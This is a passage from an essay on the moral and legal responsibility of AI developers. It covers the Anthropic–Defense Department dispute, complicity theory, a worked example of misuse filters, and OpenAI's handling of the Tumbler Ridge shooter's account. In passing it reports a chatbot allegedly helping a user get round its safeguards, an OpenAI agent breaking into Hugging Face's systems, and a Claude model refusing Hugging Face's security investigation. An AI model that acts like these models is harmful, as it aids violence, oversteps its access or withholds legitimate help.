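Hegseth angrily complained in public that Anthropic had tried to "seize veto power" over military operations, and there is a serious argument behind his complaint. Voters can remove a president, Congress can refuse to fund a programme, and officers must obey the laws of war, but nobody elected Amodei. Americans disagree about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and elected institutions exist partly to settle such disagreements. If Anthropic may forbid two lawful uses because of its values, another supplier with different values may forbid two others, and the armed forces would have to plan around several companies' moral objections.

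The department also has a practical worry. Suppose a hundred drones are flying towards a ship and the crew has twenty seconds to respond. The captain may want a system that picks its own targets, because no human could do it in time. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad idea, because no captain should have to call a software company while drones are approaching.

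A supplier that trains its values into a model is also harder to predict than one that sells trucks. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin answered that every such model is a black box, so this was no reason to single out Anthropic. She was right, but customers who cannot look inside a product have good reason to care whether they trust its supplier.

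### The argument for Anthropic

A supplier that declines to sell something is not giving orders to the buyer. Anthropic could not stop an operation, and the department could go elsewhere, as Hegseth said and events soon showed. "Veto" would be a fair word if Anthropic were the only supplier, or if all the frontier developers imposed the same limits. The few companies at the frontier might one day do that, but they had not by February 2026.

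Amodei's concession that the department makes military decisions therefore doesn't contradict his refusal. He distinguished decisions about particular operations, which belong to the department, from the general terms on which a company supplies its product. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic made it harder to believe. An executive's question about one operation and talk of exceptions by telephone both suggest that the company wanted a say in operations.

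Even a narrow view of a developer's duties supports the exception for autonomous weapons. A developer that answers only for its role still owes its customers competent work and honesty about what its product can't do. A company that makes parachutes should not sell one for a jump in which it expects the parachute to fail. The department could reply that it knows more about war than Anthropic does, and that a commander may accept the risk of a faulty weapon when the alternative is worse. That might be true for the crew of the ship, but it is less convincing for a weapon that hunts people in a town, because the civilians there have not accepted that risk.

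The exception for surveillance is a moral refusal, so it is the one that tests whether lawfulness is enough. Amodei's reason resembles Luban's point about informal obstacles. The government could always have paid analysts to compile a life history of every American from records it had bought, but it would have needed impractically many analysts. That cost protected people, so legislators had less reason to protect them. AI removes the cost, but the law stays the same. A developer that justifies this use by saying it is legal would be treating the law as a decision to allow it, although legislators never had to make that decision.

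One weakness in this argument is that Amodei assumes he knows what the law will be once it catches up. He mentions that members of both parties in Congress oppose the purchase of such records, but that doesn't show that a majority does. Congress might consider the matter carefully and allow the purchases. Pepper would have told Anthropic to take its case to the legislators and meanwhile to supply what is lawful.

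But someone has to decide what is lawful, and under an "any lawful use" clause the department's own lawyers would do so first. People rarely find out that an agency has compiled a file on them, so few could object. The teacher can take her landlord's notice to a judge, but she could not challenge a file she had never heard of. An opponent and a judge are the most important things here that lawyers have and developers lack, and without them Anthropic had good reason to decline.

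The department was equally entitled to stop buying from Anthropic. Even Lin, who called the government's measures "illegal and baseless", said the department was free to choose another vendor. But the argument from democracy does not justify the rest of what Hegseth did. He also ordered every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this.

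Such punishments also affect what other suppliers have to answer for. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A developer that gives in to a threat of ruin has a partial excuse. If the government compelled a developer to supply its model under the Defense Production Act, that developer would have a better excuse, much like a barrister who had to take the next client in the queue. A developer that signs willingly has to defend the uses it agreed to, and their lawfulness is only part of a defence.

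### What would settle the point

A statute on the disputed uses would do more to resolve the conflict between Anthropic and the department than any ruling on procurement law. If Congress banned the use of AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased records, an "any lawful use" clause would no longer cover that use, and the two sides would have no reason to argue about it.

If Congress instead allowed it, with conditions such as a warrant and an independent audit, Anthropic could no longer say that the law had not caught up. It could still decline, as Wendel would let a lawyer refuse work on grounds of conscience, but it would be disagreeing with elected legislators who had answered the same question. A developer that did supply the model would have a much better excuse than it has now, and the audit would give it some evidence that the department was following the conditions.

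A statute could settle only part of the argument about weapons. Congress can decide who must approve an attack and who answers for a mistake, but it can't make a model reliable. Independent testers could measure reliability by comparing the model's errors with those of trained soldiers under realistic conditions, and Anthropic and the department could agree in advance on an acceptable error rate. Amodei objected mainly to the current state of the technology, so good results should change his mind. The department should worry about a model that does poorly, even if its contracts allow it to use one.

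Even if the D.C. Circuit rehears the case and rules for Anthropic, the government could still lawfully buy the records, and the department could still refuse to deal with any developer that objected.

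## Whether a user's free choice relieves the developer

A developer whose model helped a user commit a crime can argue that the user knew what he was doing and chose to do it. People readily accept that argument from a shop that sold a kitchen knife later used in a crime, and lawyers have developed a legal doctrine from it.

### The intervening act

Hart, who told the story of the drunken sea captain, set out the doctrine with another legal philosopher, Tony Honoré. It applies when somebody does harm by exploiting a situation that another person created. If his intervention was "free, deliberate, and informed" and the two were not acting together, the person who created the situation is normally not criminally responsible for the harm. Lawyers call the later act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act, and say that it breaks the chain of causation. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021)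 recounts a case in which the House of Lords relied on the doctrine. A man supplied a drug to an addict, who injected it and died, and the Lords held that the supplier had not caused him to inject it.

It is slightly misleading to say that a later free choice "breaks" the chain of causation, because the earlier act is still a cause. Gardner's encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* describes a police officer who comes to investigate a burglary and steals the householder's wallet. The burglar helped to cause the second theft, because the officer would not otherwise have been in the house, but a court would probably not hold the burglar responsible for it. The doctrine is a way of selecting among causes. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds experimental support for Hart and Honoré's view that people make this selection by looking for free choices and abnormal events.

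The bank fraud fits the formula well because the man knew the letters were false and sent them anyway, and nobody at the developer was working with him.

Courts don't apply the formula consistently, though. When a police officer fires at a gunman and kills the hostage he is using as a shield, the officer's shot is voluntary, yet the gunman is still responsible for the death. In a more recent English case, a woman poured acid over a former lover while he slept. His wounds never healed, and he eventually asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where doctors gave him a lethal injection. The trial judge thought that these later choices broke the chain. The Court of Appeal disagreed and said a jury should decide whether she had murdered him. (The jury convicted her of a lesser offence.)

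*Novus Actus and Beyond* therefore prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's test: the more predictable a person's reaction is, the less it relieves whoever prompted it of responsibility. Feinberg also considered how strong the prompt was. The acid attack would have driven almost anyone to despair, so the attacker was partly responsible for the victim's decision to die.

A developer can expect some of its users to commit fraud, even if it can't predict which ones, so it gains little from arguing that the fraud was unforeseeable. Its stronger defense is that access to a letter-writing tool would tempt very few people into fraud, so the explanation for the crime lies mostly in the person who committed it.

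Gardner similarly distinguishes between reasons and opportunities. We bear more of the risk of what other people do if we gave them a reason to do it than if we only gave them the opportunity. A model usually provides only an opportunity. But suppose a user is wondering whether to steal from his aunt, and the model assures him that she deserves it. He now has a reason he lacked before, and the developer has a weaker claim that the choice was entirely his own.

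A developer can also argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) imagine someone who builds an automated tool for testing computer networks and gives it good safeguards. A user then replaces the tool's model with a far more capable one, which gets round the safeguards in a way nobody could have predicted. Happe and colleagues think that the toolmaker contributed to the resulting harm, but that the case for blaming him is weak because it would judge him by what became known only later. The developer of the new model could not use this defence if it had released the model without testing what it could do.

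Some people have a special duty to guard against what others choose to do. In the English case of *Dorset Yacht*, a government department sent young offenders on an outing to the seaside, where they damaged some yachts. Because the department had custody of them, it had to answer for the damage. A developer does not have custody of its users, but it comes closest to the department's position when it reopens an account it had suspended for fraud.

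The doctrine protects a supplier least when he knows what the buyer intends. In English law, someone who sells a gun knowing it is for a murder can be an accomplice even if he does not care whether the victim lives or dies.

### Complicity

*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as contributing to somebody else's wrongdoing. A getaway driver is more than complicit, because he has adopted the robbers' plan and carries out part of it, which makes him one of the robbers. Someone who pardons the robbers years later is not complicit, because he contributes nothing to the robbery.

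They also have a formula for how much blame a complicit person deserves, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* takes from their 2013 book:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how serious the main wrong is. Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew he was contributing and knew the act was wrong. Contribution depends on how essential his help was, how close it was to the harm and whether he could have reversed it, among other things. Shared purpose is how far he wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

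Suppose we score responsibility and contribution from 0 to 1, and badness and shared purpose from 0 to 10. Blame is then (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose). A man who willingly sells a gun for a murder, and only wants the money, might get (1 × 10 × 0.5) + (1 × 0) = 5. If he also hates the victim, his shared purpose might be 4 and his blame 9. If someone forces him to hand over the gun, his responsibility is 0 and so is his blame.

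Nobody could measure these things precisely, but the formula is useful because it separates them. A person can deserve blame for helping with a wrong he did not want. A developer that says it never wanted anybody to use its model for fraud has therefore addressed only the second half of the sum, which concerns what it wanted.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases accountability on people's intentions instead of their contributions. Under his Complicity Principle, quoted by Pauer-Studer (2018) in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrongdoing is accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make. In *Problematic Accountability*, Kutz (2010) applies this to the bombing of Dresden, holding each airman accountable for the destruction even if it would have been just as bad without him.

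People sometimes deny that they are taking part. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some are for making land mines. He may dislike this, but by continuing to work with the company he takes part in what it does. Miriam, a pacifist, does research in a university laboratory that the US Defense Department pays for. Kutz rejects her defence that she only works in the lab, because her work there makes sense only as part of the department's project. Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on what people can believe about themselves, since some people are very good at self-deception. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the organisation's aims and rules.

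These cases fit a developer's staff, who share a project with their employer, better than the developer itself, which shares no project with an anonymous fraudster. Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) calls the developer's kind of help facilitation, which means aiding others in a wrong without intentionally promoting it. The Complicity Principle therefore doesn't cover most misuse of models. It would cover a developer that knowingly built a model for a gang of fraudsters, even if the gang would have managed without the developer's help.

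### A locksmith, a gun dealer and a model

A locksmith teaches a class on opening locks, and one of her students later burgles a house. The student's free choice relieves her on all of these accounts, because she gave him no reason to burgle anyone, knew nothing of his plan and shared no project with him. Happe and colleagues compare building automated hacking tools to teaching people how to hack. Scholars who have studied hacking courses think the courses are necessary, because nobody can train competent defenders without teaching attacks, but they recommend codes of conduct and supervision. The locksmith needs some caution too, and should refuse if a student asks how to open the lock on his ex-wife's front door.

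A customer pays a gun dealer in cash, wants the quietest pistol in the shop and asks how long the police usually take to reach a certain street. The dealer does not know that the man is planning a murder. But for Lepora and Goodin, someone can be to blame if he should have known, so the dealer cannot protect himself by not asking questions. He is less to blame than a dealer who has heard the whole plan, although both contribute equally to the murder.

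A model that writes a fake bank warning does part of the criminal's work, unlike the locksmith or the dealer. If a clerk in the developer's office had written forty such warnings on request, most people would call him one of the fraudsters. The model does the same work, but nobody at the developer has read the warnings.

A developer might be only supplying a tool, or it might be taking part in what the user does with it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* contrasts a researcher who improves face recognition with consultants who customise and install a system that lets an oppressive government track innocent people. The researcher contributes to the harm but may not be to blame, whereas the consultants take part in it. The developer of a general-purpose model has intentions like the researcher's, but its product does about as much of the work as the consultants do.

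That makes the developer a contributor, though its contribution is larger and more direct than that of most toolmakers. How much blame it deserves depends mainly on what it knew, or should have known, about how its model responds to such requests. If it had trained the model to write fake warnings for a customer it knew was a fraudster, it would be taking part, like the consultants.

The user's choice also protects the developer less when the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task with little supervision. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, write that chatbots' effects on society are "largely filtered through human agents". With a chatbot, the fraudster could read each draft before he sent it. If he instead tells an agent to find pensioners, write to them and collect the money, nobody makes another choice before the teacher loses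 money.

A user who instructs an agent to do harm is still fully to blame, like a man who kills with a spring-gun, which Gardner counts as killing directly. His instruction came after the developer released the model, so it can still count as an intervening act. But the developer can no longer say that a person looked at the model's output and decided to use it. Unlike a gunmaker, the developer may also be able to stop the agent partway through if it runs on the developer's own computers.

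### Whether someone else would have helped

Suppliers often say that refusing would achieve nothing because the customer would go elsewhere. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) examined a version of this argument through the story of George, who has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. He has poor health and small children to support. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a man who will pursue it with much more zeal.

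If only the results matter, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what we do, as opposed to what other people will do if we refuse. George's opposition to these weapons may also be a commitment he has built his life around, and telling him to set it aside because another man would pursue the work more zealously is an attack on his integrity.

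A developer could accept Williams's view of George and still defend itself. Integrity matters because people have lives and consciences, and it is unclear whether a company has anything comparable. If a careless rival would serve the same customers without any safeguards, a developer that withdraws to avoid taking part in harm may leave the victims worse off.

But the laboratory has only one post, so if George takes it, the zealous chemist cannot. A developer that helps a fraudster does not remove its rival from the market, and the fraudster may well use both models. The developer would have to show that its presence draws business away from the careless rival or makes the rival more careful. That could be true, but it does not follow from the rival's existence alone.

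Another difficulty is that every supplier can use the same argument. If four developers would all help the fraudster, each can truthfully say that its refusal would change nothing, so none would have to answer for the help he got. Kutz's principle blocks this excuse only for people taking part together. Gardner's entry suggests a reply that also applies to suppliers. Even if a murderer could easily have got a different gun, the seller of the one he used still helped to cause the killing that took place, because it was a killing with that gun.

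Lepora and Goodin can reach a similar result. They call a contribution essential if, in every situation much like the real one, the wrong would not have happened without it. A contribution is potentially essential if the wrong would have depended on it in only some of the ways events might have gone. A second sniper who waits in case the first one misses makes a contribution of this kind. Potentially essential contributions count for less than essential ones, so a developer with equally good rivals still has a contribution to answer for, but a smaller one.

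Having rivals matters more when the developer is deciding what to do next, because a refusal prevents less harm if the user can get the same help elsewhere. Even then, the developer should check that the user can. The rival model may be worse or more expensive, and some people give up after one refusal. Rivals may also start refusing once one developer does.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has 100 million users, and each year 100 of them make one attempt at a serious crime. The model's help raises their success rate from 2% to 5%, so 5 succeed instead of 2. The developer then installs a filter that stops 80 of the 100 from getting help.

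| Situation | Criminals who get help | Crimes per year | Added by any model | Added through this developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No models | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model without a filter | 100 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter, no rival model | 20 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Filter, half of the 80 get equal help elsewhere | 60 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The fractions are averages, so 0.6 crimes a year means about three crimes every five years. In the last row, 40 of the people the filter stopped go to a rival, whose model adds 1.2 crimes a year. The developer contributes only to the 0.6 that come through its own model. The filter prevents 2.4 crimes a year if there is no rival and 1.2 if there is.

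The figure of 0.6 extra crimes may still overstate the difference the developer makes. If half of the 20 people who got past the filter would otherwise have gone to the rival too, there would have been only 0.3 fewer crimes without the developer's model. That is the developer's marginal contribution, while 0.6 is the number of extra crimes its model in fact helped bring about.

The filter also stops honest people. If it wrongly refuses one user in 10,000, it turns away 10,000 people a year, or about 4,200 for every crime it prevents when there is no rival. If each crime is a $40,000 fraud like the one against the teacher, preventing 2.4 a year saves $96,000. In purely financial terms, the filter is worth having only if the average wrongful refusal costs an honest user less than $9.60. If the crimes were mass poisonings, the developer should accept far more refusals.

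A rival halves the filter's benefit, but that alone is not a good reason to drop the filter, because honest users can go to the rival too. If half of them get equal help there, the filter prevents 1.2 crimes and leaves 5,000 honest people without help, which is still about 4,200 people for each crime prevented. Anyone who discounts the benefit because criminals have alternatives should discount the harm to honest users for the same reason.

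Some refusals do much more than $9.60 worth of harm. After an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face wanted to use one of Anthropic's Claude models to investigate. According to Happe and colleagues, the model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. A smaller company might not have known which other model to use during a break-in.

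A defender of limited duties would blame the 100 criminals for all of the crimes, whether the model added 3 or 0.6. She could see the filter as part of competent design, but if she shared Pepper's fear of gatekeepers, she would worry about the 10,000 refusals. She might prefer a narrower filter that prevented 1.5 crimes by stopping 50 criminals and refused only 500 honest users.

If the developer were fully responsible, it would have to justify both its decision about the filter and the 0.6 crimes that remain. It could perhaps justify those crimes by the good the model does for the other 99,999,900 users. If the crimes were grave, it would struggle to justify having no filter. It could consider the rival when estimating how much the filter would achieve, but could not use the rival as an excuse for helping.

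Someone who favours graded responsibility would ask how the 20 got past the filter. The developer has little to answer for if they used a trick nobody had seen before, but much more if five of them had accounts that banks had already reported, even though those five add only 0.15 crimes a year. If the developer had published the model's weights, all 100 might have removed the filter, and the model would again add 3 crimes. On all three positions, the rival and its users answer for the 1.2 crimes that the rival's model added.

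### Evidence on how much models add

In real cases, nobody knows the success rates or how many people go elsewhere after a refusal. Reports of actual misuse give some idea of what models contribute, but not in a form that could go in the table.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used software originally designed to test a network's defences. They ran it on cheap open models, or on models they reached through illegal resellers. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but good security practice could prevent nearly all of them.

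Models can still add substantially to crime without teaching anyone a new method, because people tend to do something more often when it becomes easier. The worked example kept the number of attempts at 100. If the model's help led the same people to make 200 attempts, 10 would succeed, and the model would have added 8 crimes instead of 3.

The finding partly supports developers who say that criminals can go elsewhere, because open models do give them an alternative. But an attacker who buys access to a closed model from an illegal reseller is still using that model, and its developer may be able to cut him off.

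The NCSC's account cannot show how many of these attacks would have happened without AI, or how much any one developer's model contributed. Part of the rise may reflect easier detection, since the NCSC says these tools are noisy and easy to spot. Assessments are also changing quickly. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, earlier in November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of weaknesses software companies were finding. By December, the NCSC was warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

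On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had stopped two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there.

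Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Yet the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material, though they did make some fake leaked documents with it. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by its local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians. Those employees may have contributed more to the campaign than ChatGPT did, but Lepora and Goodin would not blame them, because they acted in good faith.

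A campaign's importance is a poor guide to how much a model added to it. OpenAI could see what the operators did with ChatGPT, but not what they did with other companies' models or without AI, so it cannot tell how well they would have managed without ChatGPT. It also cannot count the campaigns it failed to notice. The operators told their superior that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

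Researchers could fill part of this gap by giving similar people the same task, some with a model and some without, and comparing how many succeed. This experiment would not show what banned users do next. To learn that, developers would have to compare records and check whether people banned by one became customers of another.

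## What developers and their staff owe once they learn of a danger

A developer that bans a user for planning violence stops its model from helping him. But the people he wants to hurt are still in danger, and the developer may be the only one who knows. Most people would expect a shopkeeper to refuse to sell a knife to a man who is threatening his own brother, and also to call the police. Reporting a user is a harder decision for a developer, which has usually promised its users some privacy. Lawyers and therapists promise much more, and their professions have had to decide when that promise no longer applies.

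### When lawyers and therapists may break a confidence

American lawyers must keep secret almost everything they learn from representing a client. But Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with their own changes, allows a lawyer to reveal what she reasonably believes is necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The association's commentary gives the example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. His lawyer may tell the authorities if there is a substantial risk that people who drink the water will become dangerously ill.

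The exception was narrower from 1983 to 2002, when it covered only crimes by the client that were likely to cause imminent death or serious injury. A lawyer who knew about an accidental spill had to keep quiet. Neither version would have let the Lake Pleasant lawyers speak, because the victims were already dead. The model rule permits disclosure but does not require it, although a few states, such as Illinois, do.

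California requires more of therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly but released him because he seemed rational. According to Tarasoff's parents, the psychologist's superior then ordered no further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

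Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The state legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

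In both professions, then, the rules of the role allow people to protect strangers. A lawyer who reports the poisoned water is following the rules of her profession. A developer that wants to be judged only by the duties of a role can't assume that those duties are owed only to its users. Pepper's defence of the lawyer's role doesn't support silence here, since it covers only lawful aims.

It is less clear whether a developer is required to report a danger or only allowed to. The common law does not usually require people to protect strangers from somebody else's crimes, and the California court made an exception because of the therapist's special relationship with his patient. A therapist also meets the patient and is trained to judge how dangerous he is, while a developer's reviewer sees only text, which might be a plan, a joke or part of a novel.

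Someone who knows about a serious danger and can reduce it with a phone call has a strong moral reason to make the call, whatever her job is. That reason doesn't depend on having contributed to the danger, so it applies even if the model refused every request.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI has admitted that it banned an account without telling the police about it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, the company's vice-president of global policy wrote that in June 2025 its automated system had detected an account that broke its usage policy (O'Leary, 2026). Staff reviewed whether to ban the account and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so.

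The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

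O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, the means and the timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police.

She also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". The letter came only 16 days after the shooting, so the company seems to have been rethinking its threshold before the attack. It evidently did not apply the new thinking to this account in time. As a precaution, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had banned for violence. This would have taken fairly little work, since staff had already read the worst of them.

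OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Newsday. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Altman accepted that OpenAI had to answer for its decision, but he did not concede that the company had broken the law or say whether the decision had been unreasonable when staff made it.

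OpenAI described its current procedure on 28 April in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software flags conversations, and trained staff read them in context and pass a small number of serious cases on for deeper investigation. The company tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The word "imminent" is a problem because the danger in June 2025 may have been real without being imminent. Van Rootselaar attacked the school eight months after the ban. The American Bar Association removed the word from its rule in 2002, and its commentary now also covers a present and substantial threat of harm at a later date. OpenAI's more flexible criteria may have the same effect in practice. But "reasonably certain" is also a demanding standard, and nobody has shown that a careful reader in June could have been reasonably certain of an attack.

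### What the plaintiffs allege

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. According to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), they allege that the safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that management chose only to close the shooter's account. They also claim that ChatGPT was a defective product.

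Accounts differ on how many OpenAI staff wanted to call the police. The Next Web (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen staff reviewed the conversations and some recommended calling. A separate suit in British Columbia alleges that about a dozen saw an imminent risk, according to Courthouse News' *Family claims OpenAI ignored warning signs ahead of Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. Plaintiffs in the American cases now refer to two reviewers who thought the threat was credible. OpenAI acknowledges that it considered referring the case to the police and decided against it.

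Thirty people who were at the school during the attack, including students and teachers, filed further suits on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their new allegation that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane overruled the safety team to protect the company's image. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and denied that public relations played any part, but no court has tested either account.

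British Columbia's attorney general announced the province's own lawsuit against OpenAI on 21 September (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). Eby had already accused the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

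The magazine Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, also reported that in the conversations ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and told her how to get around its safeguards. If this is true, OpenAI would have to answer for what its model contributed as well as for the company's silence.

### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, saying that local courts and jurors were "best suited" to judge them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California.

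On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports two main arguments. The first is that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. That might defend what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, but it does little to explain why the company did not call the police. The second is that neither OpenAI nor Altman had a duty to warn anyone.

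Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued that OpenAI had a duty similar to the one California places on psychotherapists, because some users, including Van Rootselaar, treated ChatGPT much like a therapist. OpenAI replied that neither ChatGPT nor the defendants are licensed psychotherapists under California law.

That may well be a good legal answer, since courts are usually reluctant to create new duties to control other people, but it is a poor moral one. People without a licence can still see that a credible plan to shoot schoolchildren is a reason to call the police, and a company that denies having a therapist's duties cannot easily say it is bound by a therapist's strict confidentiality. Licensing matters more to whether OpenAI's reviewers had the skill to recognise a credible plan.

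Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December that, from 8 December, the public may see most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that those about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts companies from disclosing users' messages, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it lets providers tell the authorities about emergencies that threaten someone's life. As of 5 December, Corley had apparently not decided whether the suits can go ahead, so there is still no ruling on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

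OpenAI has also denied such a duty in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. In September 2026 the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her claim, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October a widow told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor had filed another suit in August (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). None of these reports mentions a ruling on OpenAI's duty.

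The claim that OpenAI could not have known of the danger is much stronger for Florida than for Tumbler Ridge, unless evidence emerges that someone at the company read the Florida gunman's conversations. On the graded view, that difference should matter a great deal. OpenAI would still have to explain whether reasonable monitoring would have found the conversations, but it would not have to answer for staff who read them and did nothing.

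### The costs of reporting

If developers responded to Tumbler Ridge by reporting every worrying conversation, they would expose many people who were never going to hurt anyone. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a report puts those things in a police file under the user's name.

Reporting might also stop people from seeking help. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may need to talk about them, but he may keep quiet if he expects the police to find out. Justice William Clark made this objection in his dissent in *Tarasoff*. Eric Goldman, a law professor, raised a related worry with NPR, that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them.

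There is some evidence for Clark's objection. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states as they adopted different rules on therapists' duty to warn, and estimated that making warnings compulsory increased homicides by 5%. That seems high, given that most killers are not in therapy, and the states may have differed in other ways. Chatbot users may also react differently from patients. But the estimate is a reason not to assume that more reporting always saves lives.

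Young users could suffer most from mistakes. If a 15-year-old writes a story about a massacre at a school like his own and the police visit his home, his school may exclude him and his parents may punish him, even if the officers decide he is no threat. A bullied girl who fantasises about revenge may need an adult to talk to, and a police visit could teach her never to mention it again. When OpenAI detects possible acute distress in a child, it may alert parents with linked accounts, and it says it tells them only what they need to know to keep the child safe. Alerting a parent is gentler than calling the police, but it could harm a child who is afraid of that parent.

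Developers can take some precautions without reporting a user to anyone. On 30 October OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT says about past mass attacks, for users of all ages. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that ChatGPT will be more cautious when recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI is working to apply the same extra caution to users it thinks are under 18, even without warning signs. A teenager who gets a less detailed answer to a history question loses something, but much less than one whom the police question by mistake.

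### Why most alarms are false

Violence is so rare that even very accurate detection software will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose that 100 of a model's 100 million users are planning to kill somebody. If the developer's software detects 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users, it will flag about 100,000 harmless people.

Reviewers then read every flagged conversation and decide whom to report. With a low threshold, they report 80% of the planners they see and 1% of the harmless people. A high threshold lowers those rates to 40% and 0.1%.

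| Group | Planning to kill | Harmless | Share who are planning to kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 90 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
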